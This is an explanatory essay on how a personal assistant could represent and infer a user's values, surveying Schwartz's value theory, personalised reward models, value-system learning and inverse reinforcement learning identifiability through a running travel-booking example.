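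Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while opposite values compete. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, often has to give up some security. A high score on one value makes a high score on its neighbours more likely, so a person's ten scores are not independent. Schwartz and his collaborators later refined the list to 19 narrower values, splitting power, for instance, into power over people and power over resources.

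*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use the theory's values as dimensions for AI. The team took 2,500 questions that might provoke harmful answers, such as how much a hitman costs, with two chatbot responses to each. They gave every response a vector of ten numbers, one per value. A number is 1 if the response supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. GPT-4 labelled each response five times with different prompts, and a majority vote decided the label. When the five labels disagreed a lot, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision. The vectors describe pieces of text rather than people, and they can't express priorities, which are mostly what a personal assistant needs. A response that supports both security and achievement gets 1 for each, which doesn't show which value matters more.

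A language model needs to recognise Schwartz's values before it can place people or texts in his value space. Chetvergov and colleagues gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked for the three values that fitted best. Across the 20 models with usable output, the first answer matched the reference label 68% of the time, and one of the three answers matched it 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, gave the right first answer 86% of the time. About half of the errors were neighbouring values, roughly twice as many as when the same wrong answers were randomly reshuffled.

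Many of the errors went in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. A demand for equal treatment of everyone thus gets recorded as kindness towards people close to the writer. The models also labelled conformity as security far more often than the reverse. Reading more of a person's writing won't correct this, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Error rates also varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases, so a person's profile could depend on which model read their messages.

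Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since two people who labelled the same text agreed only 62% of the time. Ordinary writing is probably harder to label, though, because Chetvergov and colleagues selected texts on which two language models had already agreed. The models agreed on about a third of the candidates they both labelled.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, looked for Schwartz's circle inside language models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a *steering vector* is a change to the activations that pushes the output towards something, such as security. Abootorabi and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of 20 values (the refined 19 plus objectivity) and measured the similarity of every pair. They compared the results with a perfect circle that has a value every 18°, where neighbouring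 values have a similarity of cos 18° ≈ 0.95, values a quarter of the way round from each other have a similarity of 0, and opposite values have a similarity of −1.

The best match was a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the pairs came in exactly the predicted order. It came from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The best correlation in the tuned version was 0.33. Finding the vectors by averaging activations over many contrasting examples recovered part of the circle. Optimising a vector directly for its effect on the output recovered almost none of it, although such vectors steered the model about as well. An assistant can therefore write text that expresses security without representing how security relates to other values. If a user scores high on security, the assistant's designers shouldn't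 rely on the model to infer that the user probably cares less about excitement.

### Advice that follows a value profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested whether these coordinates help an assistant give personal advice. They used data from 959 people in the United States who had completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how similar the person described in each of its 57 items is to them. The score for a value is the average of its items minus the respondent's average over all values, so a positive score marks a value that matters more to the respondent than most others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible and paired them with dilemmas from a set of 1,501 written by a language model.

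The system doesn't use the whole profile to answer a question. A classifier first gives each of the 19 values a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question at hand. The system multiplies this by the user's score and keeps the two highest results:

priority of value v = user's score for v × relevance of v to the question

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a safe job to start a company. Self-direction and security each have a relevance of 1, and achievement has a relevance of 0.5. The user's scores for self-direction, security and achievement are 0.9, −0.4 and 1.0, which gives priorities of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5. The system therefore instructs the model to emphasise self-direction and achievement, and to play down security, which is relevant but which the user ranks below their own average.

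Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each relevant value, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order of values in the user's profile. GPT-4o rated the reasoning.

| What the model had to work with | Rank correlation with the user's profile | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
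|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The values selected for the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning for them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic data barely changed the match, so an assistant that collected them for this purpose would intrude on people's privacy for almost no benefit. The model also did better with a few relevant values than with the full profile. The same ordering held for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model tested without fine-tuning. This is good evidence for showing a model only the values relevant to the question, but the system still has to store the full profile of 19 scores to select from them.

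The effect was small for human readers. In a separate test, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Selecting values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left the others nearly unchanged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure whether a response expressed the user's priorities, not whether the user found the advice helpful. Users who cared most about power or achievement got a weaker match under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the models tend to be cautious and prosocial.

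They regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and want systems to use them only with informed consent that the user can withdraw. They also warn that a profile that helps an assistant give suitable advice would help someone else write messages to persuade the user. These are serious drawbacks for a travel assistant, which would gain little from the profile. A traveller who scores high on universalism might take the bus to reduce emissions, and one who scores high on security might avoid it because it runs at night. But the list of values doesn't include speed or low price, so the profile would reveal something about the traveller's outlook on life without settling which ticket to buy.

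### Dimensions written for the task

*Value-system learning* starts from named values relevant to one domain, such as efficiency and sustainability for driving. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split it into two steps. First, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, for example judging which route is more sustainable, and the system fits a function that scores how well any route satisfies that value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the complete set of functions a *grounding*. The system then observes which routes a particular person takes and learns how much weight that person gives to each value.

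Their running example has two routes. The one through the city is quicker but wastes fuel in traffic, and scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are:

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the highway, even though they value efficiency more than sustainability and the city route is more efficient. The highway loses only 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability, so the driver would switch to the city route only if efficiency had more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability.

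The effect of weights like these depends on the units. If the designers measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and weights of 2 and 1 would now favour the city route, with a total of −9.2 against −9.6. A user who sees "efficiency 2, sustainability 1" on a settings page could easily misunderstand it. It would be clearer to show the user an actual choice that the weights imply.

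Separating the two steps is good for privacy because the grounding comes from experts and is the same for everyone, so the system only has to learn the weights from the user. With two values, the weights reduce to a single number, as with θ.

The method requires people to agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of work in another. If a user's idea of fairness differs from the experts', the system will learn the wrong weights from the user's choices. The method also assumes that people choose rationally, that a strong score on one value can make up for a weak score on another, and that nobody prefers less of a value.

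Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the road network, correlations between the values made people's weights harder to learn. If the quickest roads also save fuel, a driver who takes them reveals little about whether they wanted to save time or fuel. The problem lies in the options people face, so designers can't solve it with a better list of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to a whole society by clustering agents according to their value systems.

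A system can use both named values and task features as dimensions. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) combined Schwartz's ten values with nine features of style, such as humour and formality, to predict which of two comments a Reddit community would vote higher. They had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning the same, and trained small models on the pairs to score that attribute. Another model then learned how much each attribute counts in each community. The weights showed, for example, that a forum for questions to historians favours long answers. Because the weights describe communities, the system needs no profile of any individual, but it would favour long answers even for a member of that forum who prefers short ones.

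### Dimensions found in other people's choices

Designers don't have to name the dimensions. A table with 1,000 travellers as rows and 200 trips as columns has 200,000 cells, each holding the worth of one trip to one traveller. If all the travellers weigh only speed and cheapness, 2,400 numbers are enough to fill in the whole table, two for each traveller and two for each trip. Mathematicians call such a table *low-rank*. An algorithm can look for such a compact description in people's choices without designers specifying that the two numbers for each trip stand for speed and cheapness.

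Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this for responses from language models. They describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of reward functions that everybody shares:

reward for person i = w₁ × R₁(x, y) + w₂ × R₂(x, y) + … + w_B × R_B(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and R₁ to R_B are the shared functions. Person i's weights are never negative and add up to 1. The system learns the functions and the weights together from many users' comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and learns only that user's weights.

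Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build on a different account of preference, the ideal point model of the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Each person has an ideal point in the space and prefers whichever option is closer to it. This suits things that people want in moderation. A traveller who would like to leave at about nine prefers a train at ten to one at seven, and also to one at noon. A weight on departure time can't produce both preferences, because if later is better, noon beats ten. To avoid learning every ideal point from scratch, PAL treats it as a mixture of shared prototypes:

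ideal point of person i = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + w_K × p_K

Again, only the weights are specific to the person. Chen and colleagues also have a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt and the system compares directions instead of distances. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe and PAL on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. New users supplied fewer than four examples each on average. LoRe predicted 71% of their other choices correctly, PAL 59%, and a single reward model for everybody 61%. For users whose data was used in training, LoRe and PAL were almost equal, at 71.0% and 70.8%. LoRe's advantage with new users was smaller on a set of Reddit summaries, where they supplied 50 examples each. With the larger of two training sets, LoRe reached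 66.7%, PAL 63.8% and the single model 64.3%.

The LoRe team ran these tests of a rival method themselves, so an independent comparison would help. The choice of data also matters. Chen and colleagues complain that annotators often follow strict rubrics, which hide the differences between people that these methods are meant to find. This may partly explain why personalisation gained so little on the summaries.

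Learned dimensions need little data from each new user, but only because many other people have already contributed theirs. They can also represent tastes that users would struggle to put into words. But they can only capture differences that appeared among the original users. If none of those users minded travelling at night, no set of weights will represent a new user who does.

The dimensions are also hard to interpret. Someone can inspect the responses that score high on R₃ and guess what it measures, but the guess may be wrong. R₃ might partly track political views or health without the user or the company knowing. Garrabrant's worry about user models that nobody can inspect therefore applies even if the system stores only five numbers per person.

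### How many dimensions do values need?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, argues that machines can learn human values only if those values have few dimensions. It proposes that evolution kept the number small by passing human motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain, so that tiny genetic changes could adjust behaviour. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is good news, because we would expect it if the brain compresses them and loses some detail.

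The argument uses a bound from Abbeel and Ng's work on learning from demonstrations:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k / δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k the number of dimensions, ε the acceptable shortfall in performance and δ the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the learner looks. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps), the bound is roughly 120 million demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that values with 1,000 dimensions would be impossible to learn and that a bottleneck makes the problem about 200 times easier.

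The conclusion is too strong, because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are sufficient but did not prove that they are necessary. If the bound were a minimum, even 10 dimensions would require 120 million bookings, more than any traveller will make. LoRe made useful predictions from about four examples per new user because it had already learned the shared functions from other people. The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers, which seems about right. Fewer dimensions do make learning easier, but this bound can't establish the largest number that would work.

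The post also proposes a test in which researchers ask people to make many pairwise comparisons about values and measure how well earlier answers predict later ones. If values have k dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after somewhere between the order of k log k and k² questions. For 10 dimensions, the post's estimate is around 150 questions. But 10 × ln 10 is 23 and 10² is 100, so the estimate depends on a constant that the post doesn't derive. Predictions could also level off because the questions are too similar. A person's answers to 150 questions about trains would soon become predictable, however complicated their other values were. A convincing test would need questions from many parts of life, and some repeated questions to measure how consistently people answer.

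Readers of the post raised a deeper objection in the comments, that values may not be simple even though language models seem to represent good and bad behaviour along only a few directions. A model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" as well, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number, because the direction is useful only to a system that already knows a lot about elephants.

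This objection separates the number of dimensions on which people differ from the complexity of each dimension. The distinction is encouraging for a personal assistant, which can learn the complex dimensions from experts or other users, as value-system learning and LoRe both do, and then needs only a few numbers from the person it serves. But having few dimensions also makes people easier to profile. If ten numbers predict most of what someone would choose, an assistant that learns them from travel bookings can use them to make predictions about that person's politics or family life.

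### People who want different values

The spaces so far describe what a person cares about now. They don't record what the person would like to care about. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* also treats each value system as a point, but adds a judgement of every other point. Its author writes this as a function that takes two value systems and returns a number:

f : V × V → ℝ

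f(a, b) measures how desirable someone with values a finds having values b. For a traveller at θ = 30° who wishes they were thriftier, f(30°, 50°) is higher than f(30°, 30°), but their bookings would show only that they are at 30°.

The judgement depends on a person's current position, so it can change after they move. The post describes two meat-eaters who would both like to become vegan. One would be glad of the change afterwards and the other would regret it. The post also describes *value drift*, in which many small changes that a person doesn't mind add up to a large one. An assistant could cause this by booking slightly faster and more expensive trips each month. If the traveller got used to them, θ would fall, and the latest bookings would seem to confirm that the assistant was right.

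The post calls its model oversimplified, and the model is more useful for noticing problems like drift than for measuring anyone's values. Even if θ could take only whole degrees from 0 to 90, f would have 8,281 entries (91 × 91), nearly all of them about values the traveller doesn't hold. To estimate them, an assistant would have to ask about ambitions and regrets, which is far more personal than asking about trains. It would be less intrusive to show travellers the weights and let them choose the ones they want. This requires dimensions that people can understand, so it is much harder with learned ones.

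### Matching the space to the task

| | Schwartz's values | Task features | Learned dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users read their coordinates? | Yes, though the terms are broad | Yes, if the units are clear | Usually not |
| What do they cover? | Most of life, in little detail | One task, except for anything the designers forgot | Differences that appeared among earlier users |
| What data do they need? | 57 answers from the user | Expert comparisons and some of the user's choices | Many people's choices and a few of the user's |
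| What else do they reveal? | The user's general outlook on life | Usually little | Hard to tell |

Schwartz's values make most sense for advice about large decisions, such as whether to leave a job, when the user has agreed to fill in the questionnaire. Learned dimensions suit matters of taste such as writing style, where users find it hard to say what they want and a wrong guess does them little harm. It is uncertain what these dimensions reveal about a user, which is a reason to keep them out of uses like insurance or hiring, where somebody could act on the hidden information.

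Task features are the best choice for booking trips. The designers could add comfort as a third dimension, or keep the existing two and ask travellers to compare trips that are equally comfortable. A choice between two such trips gives evidence of how the traveller values speed and cheapness without comfort affecting the choice, and θ remains the only thing the assistant has to learn.

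## Turning choices into a region of possible values

Each choice the traveller makes rules out some of the weights they might give to speed and cheapness. The remaining weights form a region of possible values. Finding this region is easy if people always choose the trip they like best. It is harder if they make mistakes, haven't yet found out what they like, or are influenced by something outside the formula.

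### What one choice rules out

Suppose the traveller chooses trip x over trip y. If they picked the trip that is worth more to them, their weights satisfy

w·(x − y) ≥ 0

To compute the left side, the assistant multiplies each weight by the difference between the two trips on that feature and adds up the results. With two features, the weights that make this total zero form a straight line, and all the weights that fit the choice lie on one side of it. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. The region on one side of the boundary is called a *half-space*.

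From here on, trip scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, which doesn't change which of two trips is better. The traveller picks an express train that scores (0.8, 0.2) for speed and cheapness over a slow train that scores (0.2, 0.6). The difference is (0.6, −0.4), so

0.6 cos θ − 0.4 sin θ ≥ 0

For θ between 0° and 90°, this means tan θ is at most 1.5, so θ is at most 56.3°. The traveller then picks a minibus at (0.3, 0.9) over a hire car at (0.5, 0.1). The difference is (−0.2, 0.8), so tan θ must be at least 0.25 and θ at least 14.0°.

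The two choices together leave θ between 14.0° and 56.3°, a range of 42.3°, or 11.7% of the circle. Most of the circle represents tastes that hardly anyone has, such as liking a trip more the longer it takes. If the designers assume from the start that nobody wants slow or expensive trips for their own sake, the possible range for θ is only 90°, and the two choices leave 47% of that.

The order of the choices doesn't affect the region, and another choice can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. The region has no holes or separate pieces. If two sets of weights both fit a choice, any mixture of them does too, because adding numbers that are zero or more never gives a negative number. The assistant can therefore store the region as two angles and delete the choices that produced it.

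Some choices don't narrow the region. If the traveller also prefers the express to a trip at (0.1, 0.5), θ must be below 66.8°, which the earlier choices already implied. The region still contains 45°, the boundary between people who should take the original train and people who should take the night bus, so a well-chosen third question would help more than ten random ones.

### Choices that lead to other choices

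People often choose something for what it leads to. Suppose the traveller can take a taxi to the station, which scores (0.9, 0.1), or a local bus, which scores (0.3, 0.8). The taxi arrives in time for the express, the bus only in time for the slow train. The traveller takes the taxi. If the assistant looks at that step alone, it concludes that θ is at most 40.6°. But a traveller whose θ is 45° would also take the taxi, in order to catch the express.

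The assistant adds up the features of everything that follows from an action, usually discounting later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the taxi followed by the express comes to (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = (1.62, 0.28), and the local bus followed by the slow train comes to (0.48, 1.34). The difference is (1.14, −1.06), which gives an upper limit of 47.1°.

The general version starts from a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define the *consistent reward set* of a policy as all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Ng and Russell's early results on inverse reinforcement learning imply that this set is an intersection of half-spaces:

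CRS(π) = all w for which w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0, for every situation s, every action a that π takes there and every alternative b

Here Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of features after the person takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy π. Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b) correspond to x and y in the simple comparison, so a single observed action gives one half-space for every alternative the person did not choose.

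The formula also shows why a zero reward fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell found. If w is zero, each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true whatever the person did, so the zero reward belongs to every consistent reward set. In the travel example, the designers excluded zero by assuming that the traveller cares about speed, cheapness or both, and so fixed the length of w at 1. Brown and colleagues define a narrower *aligned reward set*, because a machine that acts on the zero reward, or on some other rewards at the edge of the consistent set, may do things the person would never do.

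Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why it makes sense to rule out the zero reward, which describes a person who cares about nothing. Such a person can behave identically to someone who does care, so an algorithm that always recognised people who care about nothing would misjudge some people who do care. Amin and Singh class the zero reward as *representational* unidentifiability, along with differences of units. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in the scale's starting point and step size, and they lead to the same behaviour everywhere.

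*Experimental* unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one where the system has observed the person. Amin and Singh prove that if the subject behaves optimally in every environment, an experimenter who can freely change where actions lead needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to remove this ambiguity. A travel assistant can't rebuild the railway as a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but it can offer pairs of trips that differ in other ways.

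### What more data cannot settle

Some ambiguity remains however long a system observes a person. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. If a change doesn't affect a kind of data, no amount of that data can show whether the person's reward function is the original or the changed one.

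One such change is *potential shaping*, which adds something for arriving in a situation and takes it away again on leaving:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ now stands for any function that assigns a number to each situation. Someone who enjoys each arrival at an interchange and regrets each departure by a matching amount plans the same journeys as someone who is indifferent to the place.

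Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose a train is punctual 80% of the time. A traveller who assigns a reward of 10 to a punctual arrival and 0 to a late one values the train at 8 on average. A more relaxed traveller who assigns 9 and 4 also values it at 8, so the two make the same choices about it. Finally, data can't reveal the reward for things that never happen, so a record of train journeys doesn't show how the traveller feels about ferries.

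| What the system observes without limit | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy actions in every situation | Potential shaping and shifts between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of journeys | Rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for events nobody can reach |
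| Error-free comparisons of any parts of journeys | At least the scale, at most any change that keeps zero and the order of the rewards, and rewards for impossible events |

"Noisy" means that people follow the exponential choice rule behind the Bradley-Terry model. Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than error-free ones. If a traveller picks the express 90% of the time, the rule implies that its reward is higher by log 9 = 2.20. At 60%, the difference is 0.41. A traveller who never makes errors would pick the express every time whether the difference was 2.20 or 0.41, so the choices would show only which trip is better, not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent people from its framework for this reason.

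This advantage of noise depends on the noise's exact form and on unlimited repetition, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and real people may make errors of a different form. The travel assistant doesn't need noise. Its formula ties every trip to a single angle, θ, so error-free choices between enough different pairs of trips would narrow θ down to any desired precision. This is possible mainly because the formula assumes that only speed and cheapness count.

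*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that noisy behaviour reveals a reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. A common response is to add a rule that selects one reward from each family of equivalent rewards, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does with a normalisation constraint. Such a rule makes estimates comparable between studies but, like Ng and Russell's heuristic, adds no evidence about the person.

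The remaining ambiguity is often harmless because every reward that fits the data leads to the same recommended action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommending routes on roads that people already drive can tolerate a lot of ambiguity.

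Two travellers who make the same choices in one environment may choose differently in another. If trains were punctual only half the time, the traveller who gives late arrivals 0 would value a train at 5 and the relaxed traveller would value it at 6.5. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, for a wide class of data, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can take any value in another wherever actions lead to different outcomes than before. The result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, which is reasonable here because travellers may care whether they arrive late.

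Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effect of a new policy. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. The researchers used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to infer their preferences, then simulated a lower tax combined with a higher tax on petrol. They predicted that the change would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Such predictions depend on assumptions about preferences that can't be fully checked against behaviour under the old tax.

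Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces the overall ambiguity if each settles something that the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open as long as the environment stays the same, so evidence from a second environment is usually more useful than a second type of data from the first. For example, a few choices on an unpunctual line could reveal how much the traveller minds being late, while collecting a year of extra bookings on the punctual line would be more intrusive and still not reveal it.

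### Values or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that observing a person in new environments may not remove. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour.

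If a traveller's bookings fit θ = 30° perfectly, the traveller may have those weights and choose well. They may instead have the opposite weights (θ = 210°), hate both speed and low prices, and always book the trip they like least. They may want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Or they may want only to do, at each moment, exactly what they did. All four accounts predict the same bookings, now and in future.

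Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Flipping the signs of the reward and the planner turns the sensible account into the one at 210°, so the two programs are almost equally long. The program for the habit account needs little more than a list of what the person does.

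The sensible account has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a preference for simplicity to favour the absurd accounts.

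The result about flipped signs holds in any programming language that can express basic operations briefly, and it alone shows that we can't use simplicity to tell someone's values from their exact opposite. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones has weaker support. It rests on qualitative arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.

They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be derived from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. But their agreement is limited. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

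For a travel assistant, useful assumptions are easy to find. If nobody wants slow or expensive trips for their own sake, the designers can rule out 210°. If people rarely choose wrongly when one trip is both faster and cheaper, then a traveller who keeps choosing the worse trip is probably acting out of habit or reacting to something the scores leave out. The assistant could also ask the traveller, but an answer is also behaviour, so asking helps only if the designers assume that people usually answer such questions truthfully. That assumption seems safe for questions about trains, but less safe when someone explains why they stayed in a job or stopped calling a parent, and two reasonable designers might make different assumptions there.

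### Replacing the hard region when choices are noisy

The half-space method treats each choice as proof that the person values the chosen option more. Suppose the traveller's true angle is 30°, and we multiply differences in worth by 10 to make the traveller as consistent as in the earlier examples. The traveller then picks the express over the slow train 96% of the time and the minibus over the hire car 91% of the time, so the chance of getting both answers is 87%. In the other 13% of cases, at least one answer would cut 30° out of the region, and no later answer could bring it back. With 20 questions and a 5% chance of a slip on each, the method would rule out the true angle 64% of the time.

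A *posterior* avoids this by giving every angle a probability instead of keeping or discarding it:

P(θ given the choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice 1 given θ) × P(choice 2 given θ) × …

The sign ∝ means the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. If all angles from 0° to 90° start out equally likely, the express and minibus choices produce a posterior that peaks at about 34°. The hard region, from 14.0° to 56.3°, holds 77% of the probability. An angle of 60° lies outside that region but is still 43% as likely as the peak, and a few more choices in its favour could make it the most likely angle.

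The formula doesn't explain why people depart from their usual choice. Machine-learning researchers often treat these departures as errors. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option but knows things that the observer doesn't, such as that their suitcase is heavy or that a friend is on the slow train. Both explanations can give the same probabilities, but the assistant should correct an error and respect a good private reason. To tell which it was, the assistant would have to learn about the suitcase and the friend. For a small decision, it is better to leave the reason unknown and accept a slightly wider posterior.

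The trips' scores may also be uncertain. Suppose the assistant has few records of the express and can only place that train's true speed score between 0.7 and 0.9. The choice of the express over the slow train then means that θ is at most 51.3° if the score is 0.7 and at most 60.3° if it is 0.9. The assistant can keep two regions. The inner one, from 14.0° to 51.3°, contains the angles that fit the choices whatever the true score is. The outer one, from 14.0° to 60.3°, contains every angle that fits them for at least one possible score.

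*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) does this for sequences of actions. One of its algorithms computes two sets of rewards from a fixed set of records. With high probability, the true set contains the smaller one and lies within the larger one. The method assumes that the person acts optimally, so the two sets allow for uncertainty about the world but not for the person's mistakes. It also needs data on where the options the person didn't take would have led. That data can come from somebody else who tries more of the options, and for trains much of it could come from the operator's punctuality figures, so the assistant doesn't need to collect more data about the traveller.

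### People who are still learning

Someone who has just moved to a new city may try the tram, the bus and a bicycle before settling on one. Their early choices reflect curiosity as much as preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a system can infer from watching such a person. In the paper's model, the person chooses repeatedly and experiences how good each choice turns out to be. The system sees only the choices, and what it can infer from them depends on how the person learns.

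A weak assumption is that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. A system that watches such a person can find a good option by guessing each time that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's total loss. This guarantee is modest because the system only copies the person.

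Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system can't be sure of learning much more. Suppose someone takes the tram every day. They lose nothing by doing so if the tram is worth 1 and everything else 0, or if all the options are worth the same. Any estimate is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, so the system's average error need not fall however long it watches. For the same reason, it can't reliably predict how often a noisy chooser with this person's preferences would take each option. If the tram closed for repairs, the system might have no basis for recommending an alternative.

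More is possible if the person is noisy in the right way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider someone who chooses by the exponential rule on the basis of their current estimates, while those estimates approach the truth. The system counts how often the person takes each option and works backwards:

estimated reward of an option = (log of its share of the choices − average of these logs) / β

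The constant β represents how consistently the person picks what they currently think is best. Suppose that β is 1 and that, over 100 days, the newcomer takes the tram 60 times, the bus 30 times and the bicycle 10 times. The estimated values are then 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, and only the differences between them are meaningful. The newcomer's early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as the days add up. If the person learns at a typical rate, 100 times as many observations reduce the average error to roughly a tenth. The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak if they choose some option very rarely.

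| What the system tries to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a noisy learner whose estimates improve |
|---|---|---|
| A best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How often a noisy chooser would take each option | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible |

A system that knows every reward also knows which option is best. If no estimate is off by more than some amount, the option that looks best is worse than the true best by at most twice that amount. The conjectures may therefore look odd beside the last row, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture stronger guarantees, and it is not yet known whether those are true.

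The paper contains no experiments with people, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their noisy learner isn't a realistic picture of human limits, because its estimates must eventually become perfect. The impossibility result concerns a system that only watches. An assistant can get the evidence that watching couldn't provide by asking the tram passenger to choose between the bus and the bicycle.

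The results are a good reason to be careful with early choices. A traveller who takes the minibus once out of curiosity sets the boundary at 14.0°, the same as one who has taken it for years. An assistant could give less weight to choices from someone's first weeks in a new place, or delete them once it has later ones. Deleting them would also reduce how much it stores.

### A small region in the wrong place

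Every region depends on a model of how values turn into choices. If the model is wrong, more data can make the assistant more confident without bringing it closer to the truth.

Suppose the traveller's true angle is 60°, so they care more about cheapness than speed. All the choices were for work trips, and the employer refunds 80% of the fare, so cheapness counts only a fifth as much as it does in the assistant's model. The traveller picks the express over the slow train, because 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.866 = 0.23 is above zero. By the same arithmetic, they pick the minibus over the hire car. These two choices are the same as before, so they give the same region, from 14.0° to 56.3°, which already excludes the true angle.

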